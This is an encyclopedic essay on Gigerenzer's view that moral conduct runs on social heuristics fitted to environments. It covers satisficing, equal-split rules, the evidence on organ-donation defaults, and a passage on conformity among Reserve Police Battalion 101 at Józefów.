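# Moral behavior as social heuristics fitted to environments

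## What does it mean to say that moral conduct runs on social heuristics?

Moral psychology studies why people act well or badly towards one another, and most of its explanations concern something inside the person. Virtue ethicists point to character. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg pointed to moral reasoning, which he thought develops through six stages, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt points to quick intuitions. The social-heuristics view also includes the person's surroundings. It holds that people in moral situations mostly follow simple rules for acting among others, such as doing what their friends do, and that the same rule can lead to good conduct in one place and bad conduct in another.

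*Gerd Gigerenzer, Gut Feelings*, Clavien's review of an early book on the subject, opens with a simple example of a rule that depends on its surroundings. Parent birds feed any small bird sitting in the nest where they laid their eggs. They don't need to recognise their own young, because hardly any other young turn up there. But if a cuckoo lays an egg in the nest, the same rule leads them to raise the cuckoo's chick.

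The author of that early book, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, is also the main proponent of the view. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, defines a heuristic as a mental process that ignores part of the available information and does not compute a maximum or minimum. A social heuristic is a rule of this sort for acting among other people. He gives four samples:

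- Majority copying, which he calls "imitate-your-peers": do what most of your peers do.
- The equality heuristic, also written 1/N: to distribute a resource, divide it equally among the N recipients.
- Tit-for-tat: be kind at the first meeting, then remember only your partner's last act and do the same.
- The default heuristic: if one option applies unless you act, do nothing about it.

He offers these as a starting point and admits that nobody has anything close to a complete list. Elsewhere he adds a rule of following an authority's requests, to account for Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The adaptive toolbox is the whole set of heuristics a person has available. Gigerenzer compares it to a handyman's toolbox, which holds different tools for different jobs, and he thinks that acting responsibly largely means choosing the right heuristic for the situation.

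### Five propositions and their scope

Gigerenzer sums up the view in five propositions, which run roughly as follows:

1. People in moral situations mostly satisfice, meaning that they rely on heuristics in place of computing the best action. They rarely maximize.
2. Satisficing can reach better results than maximizing.
3. The rules that people use are typically those that coordinate social life in general, and not exclusively moral rules such as "don't kill".
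4. Moral behavior results from the match or mismatch between a mind and its environment. Character, reasoning or intuition alone does not produce it.
5. Anyone who wants to improve moral behavior towards a given end may get further by changing environments than by changing beliefs or inner virtues.

"Environment" here means everything outside the agent that determines what a rule leads to: other people, laws, defaults, payoffs and institutions. He uses "moral behavior" for anything people do in morally significant situations, including wrongdoing.

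He then draws out two hypotheses. One is that moral behavior depends on both the mind and the environment, which he writes as moral behavior = f(mind, environment). The other is that the same social heuristics guide moral and nonmoral behavior.

Gigerenzer says that "much (not all)" of moral behavior rests on heuristics, and he presents the article as an invitation to discussion, not a finished theory. He also denies that it can establish what anyone's moral goals should be. People must decide for themselves whether to become an organ donor, divorce a spouse or stop wasting energy. His account is descriptive, but it has practical uses, because knowing which rules people follow helps in designing surroundings where they reach the goals they have. Gigerenzer (2008), in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?*, had already written that heuristics "are not normative ideals", though he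 added that their existence poses normative questions.

The line between describing and prescribing is blurry here. Gigerenzer says that if simple rules sometimes lead to better outcomes than calculation, philosophers who tell people to aim at the calculated best have a problem. He can also imagine the approach becoming the basis of a normative theory. Bruni, Mameli and Rini, in *The Science of Morality and Its Normative Implications*, count him among the theorists who think that the science of moral judgment can have normative implications. A fair reading might be that the view does not tell people which ends to pursue but does constrain advice about how to pursue them.

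### Small worlds, large worlds and satisficing

The theory that Gigerenzer is arguing against goes back to the seventeenth century and Blaise Pascal. To choose between actions, list the possible consequences of each, multiply the value x of every consequence by its probability p, and add up:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The rational choice is the action with the highest expected value. Utilitarians later applied this idea to happiness, and economists to nearly everything. Gary Becker, an economist who studied crime, said he was once late for an oral examination and had to choose between a car park and an illegal spot on the street. He estimated the chance of a ticket, the size of the fine and the cost of the car park, and he parked on the street. Becker thought that serious crimes, as well as petty ones, result from calculations like this.

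The method suits parking because the options are few and a driver can guess the numbers. It suits Pascal's own application much less, because he could not supply the probabilities and values. He argued that believing in God is prudent because eternal bliss or damnation outweighs the loss of a few worldly pleasures, however small the chance that God exists. Atheists have since put different probabilities and values into the formula and reached the opposite answer, and there is no way to tell from the formula who is right.

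Leonard "Jimmie" Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, used the term "small worlds" for situations, such as a lottery, in which the chooser knows every option, consequence and probability. Gigerenzer calls all other situations "large worlds". Savage himself suggested a heuristic for these called minimax, which means taking the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) notes that Savage dismissed the idea that expected-utility theory is a universal norm for individual decisions.

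Most moral situations look like large worlds. Someone wondering whether to report a colleague's fraud does not know what the managers will do, who else is involved or what options will appear next week. The trolley problem, by contrast, is a thought experiment with options and outcomes fixed in advance. A bystander can let a runaway tram kill five people or divert it so that it kills one. Gigerenzer therefore wants researchers to study moral behavior in natural settings too, and to observe what people do as well as ask them about it. He also wants them to study groups as well as isolated individuals, because people studied alone have no peers to copy.

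Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who founded the study of bounded rationality (how people decide with limited time and knowledge), introduced the term "satisficing", a Northumbrian word for satisfying. He sometimes used it for one particular heuristic, in which a person sets a level that would be good enough and takes the first option that meets it. Gigerenzer uses it for relying on any heuristic.

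The broad usage matters because other scholars have read Simon very differently. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that bounded rationality amounts to optimization under constraints, so a person who stops searching has in effect worked out that more search isn't worth the effort. Daniel Kahneman treated it as the study of how human judgment departs from full rationality. Both keep the calculated optimum as the standard. Simon once told Gigerenzer that he wanted to sue people who misused his concept for another form of optimization.

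Moral philosophers who write about satisficing have mostly assumed that it yields second-best results. Gigerenzer replies that they confuse a process with an outcome. A heuristic uses less information by definition, but whether it also does worse is an empirical question.

### How ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer's main evidence on this point comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for the mean-variance portfolio, a method of finding the best mix of assets by weighing expected return against risk. When he invested for his own retirement, he instead used 1/N, which means splitting the money equally. Gigerenzer reports that DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) calculated that, with 50 assets, the mean-variance method would need about 500 years of past data to beat the equal split.

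This is because the optimizer has to estimate many numbers, while the equal split needs no estimates. With 50 assets, the optimizer needs 50 average returns, 50 variances and a measure of how the two assets in each of the 1,225 pairs move together. Ten years of stock prices give poor estimates of these 1,325 numbers.

Statisticians describe the trade-off by dividing a method's expected squared error into parts:

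expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's average answer is from the truth. Variance measures how much the answer changes from one sample of data to the next. Noise is the error that no method could remove. Suppose the best share to put into the first of two funds is 60 percent. The equal split always puts in 50 percent, so its bias is 10 points, its variance is zero, and its squared error is 100, however much data there is. The optimizer is right on average, but with ten years of data its answers typically scatter by 20 points, which gives a squared error of 400. Its variance is inversely proportional to the length of the record, so with 40 years of data its squared error is also 100. The optimizer is therefore more accurate than the equal split only with more than 40 years of data.

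So a heuristic can win *because* it ignores information, and not merely because it saves effort. This is a real result, and it does refute the textbook idea that less effort always costs accuracy. How far it reaches into morality is less clear. Gigerenzer himself puts the step conditionally: *if* investment were a moral action, maximizing would not necessarily lead to the best outcome. Investors also agree beforehand on what counts as doing well, which people facing a moral choice often do not. And the 500 years belong to one way of optimizing. A cautious statistician who knows that her estimates are noisy can pull them back towards equal shares, and one would expect the gap to narrow. What the portfolio study supports is the "can" in the second proposition. It gives no reason to think that moral heuristics usually beat careful thought. (Gigerenzer has a separate argument against treating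 the optimum as an ideal to approach, which he takes from the economic theory of the second best.)

### Simon's scissors and the middle child

Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task environment and the actor's computational abilities. Explaining how the scissors cut requires looking at both blades. Gigerenzer treats this idea as the core of the approach. His leading moral example is organ donation, where he thinks that people in most countries follow the same default heuristic and that whether this makes them donors depends on the law.

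Suppose parents follow an equality heuristic, dividing one unit of attention each year equally among the children at home. They have two children, born three years apart, and each leaves at 18. The elder gets 3 units over three years as the only child at home, then 7.5 over the fifteen years they share, for a total of 10.5. The younger also gets 10.5, from the same fifteen shared years and then three as the only child at home. If the parents wanted to give each child the same total attention over childhood, the equality heuristic achieves that.

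Now add a third child and keep the rule.

| Years since first birth | Children at home | Attention per child per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | eldest | 1 |
| 3–6 | eldest, middle | 1/2 |
| 6–18 | all three | 1/3 |
| 18–21 | middle, youngest | 1/2 |
| 21–24 | youngest | 1 |

The eldest and youngest each get 3 + 1.5 + 4 = 8.5 units. The middle child gets 1.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 7, because that child is never the only one at home with the parents. The parents have divided fairly every day but still missed their goal. With equal gaps between births, the middle child's shortfall is half the gap, here 1.5 units, so triplets would have no shortfall.

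Hertwig, Davis and Sulloway (2002) used parental investment to show that following a rule can fail to achieve its goal, and Gigerenzer takes the example from them. In both accounts, splitting time equally among the children each day works for two children, but in larger families it gives middle-borns less time overall than their siblings, except where there are multiple births. The calculation does not show that parents divide their time this way, but distinguishing the rule from its goal only requires showing what would happen if they did.

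It also shows what the better-informed rule would require. To give each of the three children 8 units, the parents would have to favour the middle child during the twelve years when all three are at home, giving that child 5 units and each of the others 3.5. They would need to know that no fourth child was coming, and they would have to explain to the other two why the middle one gets more every day.

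Which rule is better therefore depends on what the parents want. Fit is how well a rule reaches a stated goal in a given environment. If the goal is to give the children equal childhoods, the equality heuristic fits the family with two children but not the family with three. The third birth creates a mismatch because the parents keep using a rule that no longer serves that goal. If the goal is that no child should feel slighted today, the rule fits both families. Many social goals are like the second. The *Research Report 2007–2008* of Gigerenzer's research group, the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition, lists moral defensibility and the ability to create a consensus among the goals of decisions in social environments.

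Researchers who study ecological rationality ask in which environments one rule does better than another, by some stated measure. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer describe this work as finding out which simple heuristics people use and how these heuristics exploit the structure of information in the environment.

The formula moral behavior = f(mind, environment) has little content until one specifies the rules people follow, since hardly anyone thinks that surroundings make no difference. If people follow defaults and majorities, one can predict that they will act against their declared values when the default or the majority favors something else. Someone who explains moral behavior by character or reasoning alone has no particular reason to expect that pattern. The account is weaker on environments, where Gigerenzer concedes that he has single examples and no systematic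 theory of the social environments that matter for moral behavior. Without such a theory, it will often be possible to find, after the event, some rule that matches whatever people did.

### One set of rules for moral and other matters

Markowitz divided his savings by the same rule that the parents used to divide their attention, though many people would see only the parents' choice as a moral one. Cases like this underlie the hypothesis that the same heuristics guide moral and nonmoral behavior, which is why Gigerenzer avoids the phrase "moral heuristics". He calls the line between personal taste and moral concern the moral rim, and points out that it moves. Europeans long regarded smoking near others, eating meat and wasting energy as private choices, until campaigners turned them into moral ones. He expects the underlying rules to stay the same wherever a culture draws the line.

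The idea draws on Charles Darwin, who thought that morality helped groups hold together. If so, Gigerenzer reasons, one should look for rules that coordinate people, whatever they end up doing. Copying the majority, for example, can spread donations to charity or discrimination against minorities. Gigerenzer therefore disagrees with the psychologist Marc Hauser, who proposed an innate moral grammar with principles such as "don't kill" and "don't steal". He answers that societies have accepted executions, honour killings and the sale of children, so such a list mostly reflects its authors' values.

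Gigerenzer's view also differs from rule consequentialism, the doctrine that people should follow the rules that produce the best results in the long run. Rule consequentialists still maximize, but they choose among rules rather than single acts. The rules Gigerenzer describes are typically unconscious, and the situation triggers them.

The evidence that moral and other social decisions share a single set of rules is weaker than the evidence that simple rules can work. Gigerenzer cites brain-imaging studies that found no area reserved for moral decisions and the same network active in social decisions without moral content. These findings count against a separate moral organ, but they provide little evidence about which rules people apply. A more direct test would be whether the same individuals rely on a rule in both kinds of decision, and Gigerenzer says nobody yet knows whether they do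 for the default heuristic. The argument from cultural variety also has a gap, because people can disagree about the exceptions to "don't kill" while most of them do follow some such rule. His third proposition allows for this, since it is only that people do not rely *exclusively* on moral rules.

### From *Gut Feelings* to "Moral Intuition"

Gigerenzer presented the approach to general readers in *Gut Feelings* (2007) and to moral psychologists in the 2008 chapter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied to that chapter in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* (2008). He agrees that heuristics operate in the moral domain but maintains that they lead to moral errors there. He also grants that it is contentious to treat moral problems as problems of arithmetic. This matters because calling a judgment an error requires a correct answer to compare it with, and in morals people may dispute what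 that answer is. The 2010 article can serve as a response of sorts, that anyone who calls a rule mistaken should first specify the environment and the standard.

Gigerenzer returned to this view in his 2023 book *The Intelligence of Intuition*. In its opening chapter, *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, he defines an intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly in consciousness and has reasons the person is unaware of. In the chapter on morals, *Moral Intuition*, he keeps most of his earlier position, including the shared toolbox, Darwin's group coherence and the idea that virtue lies in environments as well as in people. But he now sets out to explain intuition itself, with social heuristics as the underlying process, whereas in 2010 he set out to explain behavior and mentioned intuition mainly as one of the inner causes that cannot explain it alone. He also gives deliberation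 a clearer role. He rejects the opposition between Kohlberg's reflective moral sense and Haidt's intuitive one, and says that conclusions people once reached by thinking can become automatic over a lifetime or over generations. The book's index also lists comradeship under "ecological morality", a topic absent from the 2010 article.

Gigerenzer sometimes gives intuition more weight than reasoning. In *The Intelligence of Intuition*, a short essay with the same title as the book, Gigerenzer (2024) writes that moral intuitions mostly come first and that people use reasoning to justify them, a view close to Haidt's. Gigerenzer cites how hard it is to argue people out of their moral beliefs, but they would be about as hard to persuade if those beliefs came from upbringing, loyalty or even careful thought.

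Tying moral intuition to experience also raises a problem about feedback. Gigerenzer supports the general case for intuition with studies of experts. When experienced handball players saw a frozen scene from a match, their immediate choice was usually better than the one they made after inspecting it for another 45 seconds. He adds that this kind of learning requires feedback. A handball player finds out at once whether the ball went in, but a person who has gone along with the majority mostly finds out whether the majority approves. Long experience could therefore make moral intuitions very good at winning acceptance without making them any better at avoiding harm.

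## Do people leave defaults alone in moral matters, and what follows when they do?

Organ donation is the leading case for the default heuristic. Countries have two main kinds of law for deciding whether someone who has died consented to donate. Under an opt-in law, people are donors only if they sign up. Under an opt-out law, also called presumed consent, every adult is a potential donor unless they have objected. Both leave people free to choose, so anyone with a firm wish should have the same status under either.

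In 2003 the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published organ donation consent rates for eleven European countries. In the four with opt-in laws, the share of people registered as donors was 4 percent in Denmark, 12 percent in Germany, 17 percent in the United Kingdom and 27.5 percent in the Netherlands. In the seven with opt-out laws, the share who had not objected was 86 percent in Sweden and at least 98 percent in the other six, including 99.98 percent in Austria.

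Gigerenzer concludes that most people in all these countries leave the default alone. Generosity presumably doesn't explain why the consent rate in Austria is eight times that in Germany. Lack of information doesn't explain the gap either. A Dutch campaign sent 12 million letters to a population of about 16 million, and the consent rate hardly moved, although only 16 percent of the Dutch said in a survey that they were unwilling to donate.

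The predicted gap between stated values and conduct also appears. In a European survey, 69 percent of Danes and 81 percent of Swedes said they were willing to donate an organ after death. About 4 percent of Danes and 86 percent of Swedes were potential donors. So at least 65 percent of Danes were willing but unregistered, while at least 5 percent of Swedes counted as donors without having said they were willing. Swedes look more consistent than Danes only because the Swedish default matches what most Swedes want.

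Countries differ in many ways besides their laws, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment. They asked 161 Americans to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. 42 percent chose to be donors when the default was not to be one, compared with 82 percent when the default was to be one and 79 percent when there was no default. Changing the status took one mouse click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

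These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people follow the rule. Suppose that a share f of people keep whatever default they get, and that the rest choose for themselves, with a share w of them wanting to donate. Then:

consent under opt-in = (1 − f)w

consent under opt-out = f + (1 − f)w

The difference between the two is f. In the experiment it was 40 points, so about 40 percent of participants kept the default, and w is 0.42/0.60, or 70 percent. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans and found a much smaller effect. Consent was 62.5 percent under opt-in, 73.5 percent under opt-out and 69.7 percent with no default. So f was 11 percent and w was again 70 percent, almost exactly the share who consented with no default. The default effect is real, but its size varies widely, since the same subtraction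 for Germany and Austria gives 88 percent.

### Electricity and car insurance

Gigerenzer thinks people follow the rule of leaving defaults alone whether or not they see a choice as a moral one. The German town of Schönau made green electricity the default. Nearly half of its citizens had strongly opposed the change, yet almost all citizens stayed with green power. In towns where conventional electricity was the default, only about 1 percent switched to green.

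Few people would call the choice of car insurance a moral one. Pennsylvania and New Jersey both let drivers choose between a policy with a full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper one that restricts it. The full right was the default in Pennsylvania and the restricted policy was the default in New Jersey. According to Gigerenzer, 79 percent of Pennsylvania drivers and 30 percent of New Jersey drivers bought the more expensive policy. Chandrashekar and colleagues give 75 and 20 percent for the same study, but the gap is around 50 points in both accounts.

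So presetting an option can matter a lot in both moral and nonmoral choices. It is harder to show that one rule is responsible, because similar gaps can have different causes. A driver may assume that the state chose a sensible policy, and an electricity customer may never have opened the letter. Chandrashekar and colleagues also found that the effect did not carry over when they asked the same participants, after the organ question, whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. Consent was 60.5 percent when "yes" was the default and 61.1 percent when "no" was. The wording made a far larger difference, with 92 percent consenting when the option read "notify me" and 29 percent when it read "do NOT notify me".

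### How large are default effects?

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. On average, presetting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average gain was about 27 percentage points. By the formula above, roughly a quarter of people took whichever option was the default, which is a big effect for such a small change but well short of most people.

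The results also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a clear gain, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a clear loss. Defaults worked better for consumer choices and worse for environmental ones, which suggests that Schönau is an unusual case.

Publication bias is another concern, because an average of published studies will be too high if journals prefer studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found, if anything, the reverse. Using one method, they estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding these raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution because such checks are less reliable when results vary so much.

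In 2022 the same worry led to a dispute about nudges in general. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them, and defaults are one kind. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed those data and reduced the average to 0.04. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) compares this estimate with another correction, by Szászi and colleagues, which put the average at −0.01.

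The blog Data Colada argued that the studies were too different for a mean to be informative. Maier's group addressed this objection in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. Their letter, in a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*, had already noted that results varied in every category except finance, so some nudges might work even if the average one does not. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) later reached a similarly negative conclusion about climate policy in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, after adjusting for publication bias.

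An average near zero across all sorts of nudges shows how much selective publication can inflate a literature, and it makes the 27 points look like an upper estimate. It doesn't show that defaults in particular fail. Evidence that doesn't depend on what journals choose to publish is more useful here. Chandrashekar and colleagues registered their plan in advance and reported everything, and they still found an 11-point effect for organ donation. National consent rates don't depend on journals either, and the gaps in those rates are far larger.

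### A rule or a recommendation?

The default heuristic describes a behavior that could have several causes. Jachimowicz and colleagues distinguish three reasons people keep a default. It takes less effort (ease), they take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement), or they treat it as something they already have and are reluctant to give up (endowment). Defaults had larger effects in studies where endorsement or endowment played a bigger part.

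Someone who keeps a default because the government seems to recommend it is following advice rather than the default heuristic, which is simply to do nothing. Researchers can test for the difference. People who distrust an adviser may ignore the advice or do the opposite, whereas a rule of doing nothing can never make the default option less popular. In two of the 58 datasets, making an option the default did make it less popular, which suggests that at least some people read a message into a default and react to it. Schönau is evidence for the simple rule, because nearly all the citizens who had fought against green electricity kept it when it was the default, though they presumably didn't see it as good advice.

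Gigerenzer thinks shared defaults coordinate people. If so, that might be why the habit of leaving defaults alone survives. But it wouldn't show that people act out of habit, since they would be just as well coordinated if they all took the default as a recommendation and followed it.

In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021), presetting the desired option had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. White recalls that earlier researchers had called default effects "powerful and law-like", but these results make them look more fragile.

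This seems odd next to the national consent rates, because citizens have years to change their status. But participants in an experiment have to answer before moving on, and citizens don't. Many Austrians may never have thought about the matter. Even if heuristics can work unconsciously, someone who has never noticed a default is not obviously following a rule about defaults. The 88-point gap between Germany and Austria probably reflects both people who saw the default and kept it and people who never saw it, and the consent rates alone can't show how many of each there are.

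### From consent to transplants

A high consent rate helps patients only if it leads to more transplants. For that to happen, the person has to die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, hospital staff have to recognise a possible donor, somebody usually has to speak to the relatives, and a transplant team has to be ready.

Early comparisons suggested that opt-out laws raised actual donation. Johnson and Goldstein estimated a rise of 16 percent, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, after allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities. Abadie and Gay (2006) estimated a difference of 25 to 30 percent, allowing for factors such as fatal road accidents, a main source of organs. Gigerenzer cites their estimate and writes that proper defaults could save thousands of lives every year. These increases are much smaller than the eightfold difference in consent.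 They also come from comparing countries that may differ in ways nobody measured.

A better test is to follow the same country before and after it changes its law. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) did this in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. They identified 39 countries with presumed consent but could use only five: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Most of the others had changed their laws before reliable records began, and in some, doctors had presumed consent before the law required it.

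For each country, they estimated a starting level and a yearly trend in the odds that a person becomes a deceased donor. They then tested whether the odds shifted once the opt-out law was in force, with a separate term for the pandemic years. The odds rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the law. The switch to opt-out was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the odds (95 percent credible interval from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise). They also found that donations did not begin to grow faster after the switch.

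Their main result is a logarithmic Bayes factor of −5.07, which means the data are about 160 times more probable under a model with no policy effect than under one that includes an effect. This ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because this kind of comparison favors "no effect" when the rival model allows for very large effects. They varied this allowance from half to double and reached the same conclusion. The interval is easier to interpret, and it excludes an average gain of 25 percent in these five countries. It may be somewhat too narrow, since the model assumes that yearly donor numbers scatter around the trend only by chance.

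Relatives are probably a large part of the explanation. In Chile, Sweden and Wales, doctors need the consent of the next of kin. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates but can create uncertainty* reports the evidence Hertwig gave on this to a committee of the German parliament. He cited a comparison of 54 countries, 19 of which had opt-out laws that also let people record a wish to donate. In 15 of those 19, medical staff would overrule the recorded wish if the family objected.

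The default therefore determines the outcome only when nobody has expressed a view. Suppose that of 100 people who die and could donate organs, 40 had stated a wish, and doctors follow the wishes of relatives for another 55. The default determines the outcome only for the remaining five, so reversing it can add at most five donors. Dallacker and colleagues cite an analysis of such scenarios in which the estimated gain in recovered organs was between 0 and 5 percent.

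An opt-out law can also make the relatives' decision harder. Dallacker and colleagues point to experiments in which people saw presumed consent as a weaker sign of what the dead person wanted than an active choice. They were right to, because the more people follow the default heuristic, the less their families can learn from their legal status. Suppose that 88 in 100 people keep any default and that 80 in 100 are willing to donate. Under an opt-in law, everyone on the register chose to be there. Under an opt-out law, about 98 in 100 people end up as potential donors, and 80 of them are willing, so knowing someone's status raises a relative's confidence that the person was willing only from 80 to 82 percent.

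Active registration does seem to make organ recovery more likely. In New England from 2010 to 2012, staff recovered organs from medically suitable brain-dead patients at a rate 33 to 44 percentage points higher if the patient had registered (Kessler and Roth, 2025). Some of this difference may arise because people who register come from families that favor donation anyway.

Dallacker and colleagues suggest, as one option, that governments drop defaults and make everyone choose. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 2003 experiment, 79 percent consented without a default, but Kessler and Roth (2014), in *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer*, found that registrations in California fell when the state replaced its opt-in question with one that asked for an active choice.

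Donation rates also depend on hospitals. Spain has the highest donation rate in the world and has had an opt-out law since 1979, but its donations began to rise only ten years later, after it had set up a network of transplant coordinators and trained its staff. In Germany, which kept its opt-in law, the share of people carrying a donor card rose from 22 percent in 2012 to 40 percent in 2022, but the donation rate fell. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in health care.

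### Living donors and a dispute about the pandemic

About 39 percent of transplanted kidneys worldwide come from living donors. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, asked whether opt-out laws discourage living donation. They compared the change in living donation in six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with the change in 18 countries that kept opt-in laws. This method assumes that donation would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no country had switched.

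The number of deceased donors rose by 1.2 per million people, or 7 percent, an increase the researchers could not distinguish from no change. The number of living donors fell by 4.6 per million, or 29 percent. The change in deceased donors varied widely between countries, with gains of about 5 per million in Argentina and Wales and a loss of about 3 per million in England.

One proposed explanation for the fall in living donation is that people believe the new opt-out law has solved the organ shortage. In surveys and experiments, participants who read about an opt-out system with many registered donors were more likely to think the supply of organs was sufficient. They were also less willing to give an organ to a friend or stranger, though not to a close relative.

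The University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?* reports that Stefan Felder disputes the whole result. He argues that the comparison group includes countries such as Turkey and Cyprus, where living donation varies too much for the assumption of parallel trends to hold. Güntürkün and colleagues also assumed that people respond to a new law before it takes effect, and Felder objects that this counts pandemic years as years under the new law. When he drops that assumption, the fall in living donation disappears and the rise in deceased donation becomes statistically significant. He concludes that there is no credible causal evidence of crowding out.

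The country results partly support him. Living donation fell in all six countries, but the fall was statistically significant only in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which all switched in 2020 or 2021. But an earlier version of the study, *Negative spillover effects of opt-out defaults*, used data that stopped in 2019 and still found a fall of 3.6 per million. The pandemic can't have caused that fall, although a poor choice of comparison countries could have.

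The proposed explanation also could not account for most of the 29 percent drop in living donation. Güntürkün and colleagues found reluctance only towards people outside the close family, and by the figures they cite, altruistic gifts made up 10 percent of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom and 7 percent in the United States. If all these donors had withdrawn, living donation would have fallen by only about a tenth. The experiments make it believable that an opt-out law puts off some altruistic donors, but the large national decline is doubtful.

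Estimates of the effect on deceased donation also depend heavily on the method and the years:

| Study | Comparison | Change in deceased donation under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Goldstein | between countries, 1991–2001 | +16% |
| Abadie and Gay | between countries, with controls | +25 to 30% |
| *Negative spillover effects of opt-out defaults* | countries that switched, data to 2019 | +18% |
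| Dallacker and colleagues | five countries before and after, data to 2022 | −1.7% in the odds, not distinguishable from zero |
| Güntürkün and colleagues | six switching countries against 18 others, data to 2023 | +7%, not distinguishable from zero |

A modest gain is still possible, particularly if Felder is right about the pandemic years, but none of the estimates comes close to the difference in consent rates.

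### Relatives and hospitals are part of the environment

This evidence is consistent with the general claim that outcomes depend on environments as well as minds. Relatives, intensive-care staff and transplant coordinators are part of a person's environment, and they help decide what happens when that person leaves the default alone. But in his example, Gigerenzer treats the law as if it were the whole environment, the second blade of Simon's scissors. Almost everyone can follow a rule without changing the outcome much, because the outcome also depends on other people, who may be following rules of their own. For example, a grieving family that is unsure what to do may well find it easier to say no to donation.

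The goal of the default also matters. If the goal is to match people's legal status to their wishes, an opt-out law would fit Denmark better than an opt-in law. Even if nobody objected, it would misclassify at most 31 in 100 Danes, compared with at least 65 under the opt-in law. The two errors are not morally equal, however, since many people would think it worse to take organs from someone unwilling than to miss someone willing. If the goal is more transplants, the choice of default seems to matter much less than Gigerenzer supposed.

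Here too, there is a risk of explaining results after the fact, by crediting the law if donations rise after a switch and blaming relatives if they don't. Avoiding this requires specifying beforehand which features of the environment matter. The account should predict a clear rise where families cannot refuse and hospitals can handle more donors, and little change elsewhere. That prediction remains largely untested, because all six countries that Güntürkün and colleagues studied began with laws that still let the family refuse.

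## When does copying the majority lead to good conduct, and when to bad?

Gigerenzer's hardest case comes from the Holocaust. On 13 July 1942 Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 men, shot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and elderly people from the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander had offered beforehand to excuse some of them, but hardly anyone accepted. Gigerenzer suggests that the men followed the rule "don't break ranks". The review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists this rule among the sample heuristics in Gigerenzer's 2008 chapter. The rule is closely related to copying the majority, and it would usually do good among firefighters or nurses on a night shift.

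### The offer at Józefów

The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the day from interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion, which German prosecutors conducted mostly in the 1960s. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) describes the men as unlikely mass murderers. They were 39 years old on average, and most were dock workers, truck drivers and other laborers from Hamburg, one of the least Nazified cities in Germany. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. All of them had grown up before it came to power, so they had known other moral standards.

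Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled his battalion at dawn and, with tears in his eyes, explained the order to send the young Jewish men to a labor camp and shoot everyone else. He then said that any of his older men who did not feel up to it could step out. After a pause, one man did. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve others came forward, bringing the total to 2 or 3 percent of the battalion.

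More men dropped out as the day went on. A captain refused several who asked for other work, but some who asked a sergeant got guard duty. Some kept busy around the trucks, and others shot once or a few times and then could not go on. Browning (2024) reports in *Ordinary Men*, a chapter reprinted from his book on the battalion, that 80 to 90 percent of the men went on to kill, although almost all were horrified at first.

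Defendants in postwar trials usually argued that refusing would have meant death or a concentration camp. Browning answers that in hundreds of trials, no defendant or lawyer has documented a case of anyone being punished this way for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. In this battalion, the major had also told the men they could opt out. In an interview, Psychiatry Podcast's *Ordinary Men*, Browning says that the option stayed in effect after that first day. Opting out did have consequences, but they were modest. One man who had not joined the shooters got extra guard duty and no promotion. A lieutenant who had objected the evening before the shooting, and kept objecting openly, went home to Hamburg that November and rose in rank.

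### Several rules that predict the same act

Conformity is central to Browning's own explanation. The battalion was going to shoot the villagers whatever any one man did, so a man who stepped out left his share of the shooting to his comrades. He also seemed to be judging them. Most of those who refused therefore said they were "too weak" to kill, rather than too good, which left their comrades' standing intact. The unit was stationed among a hostile population, so a man who lost his comrades' regard had no one else to turn to.

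This differs slightly from majority copying, because someone who copies has to see what the others are doing, whereas someone who won't leave the dirty work to his friends would stay in line without looking. The default heuristic also fits, since under Trapp's offer men had to opt out, and so does the rule of following an authority's requests. All these rules predict that a man will stay in line, so his doing so can't show which one he was following.

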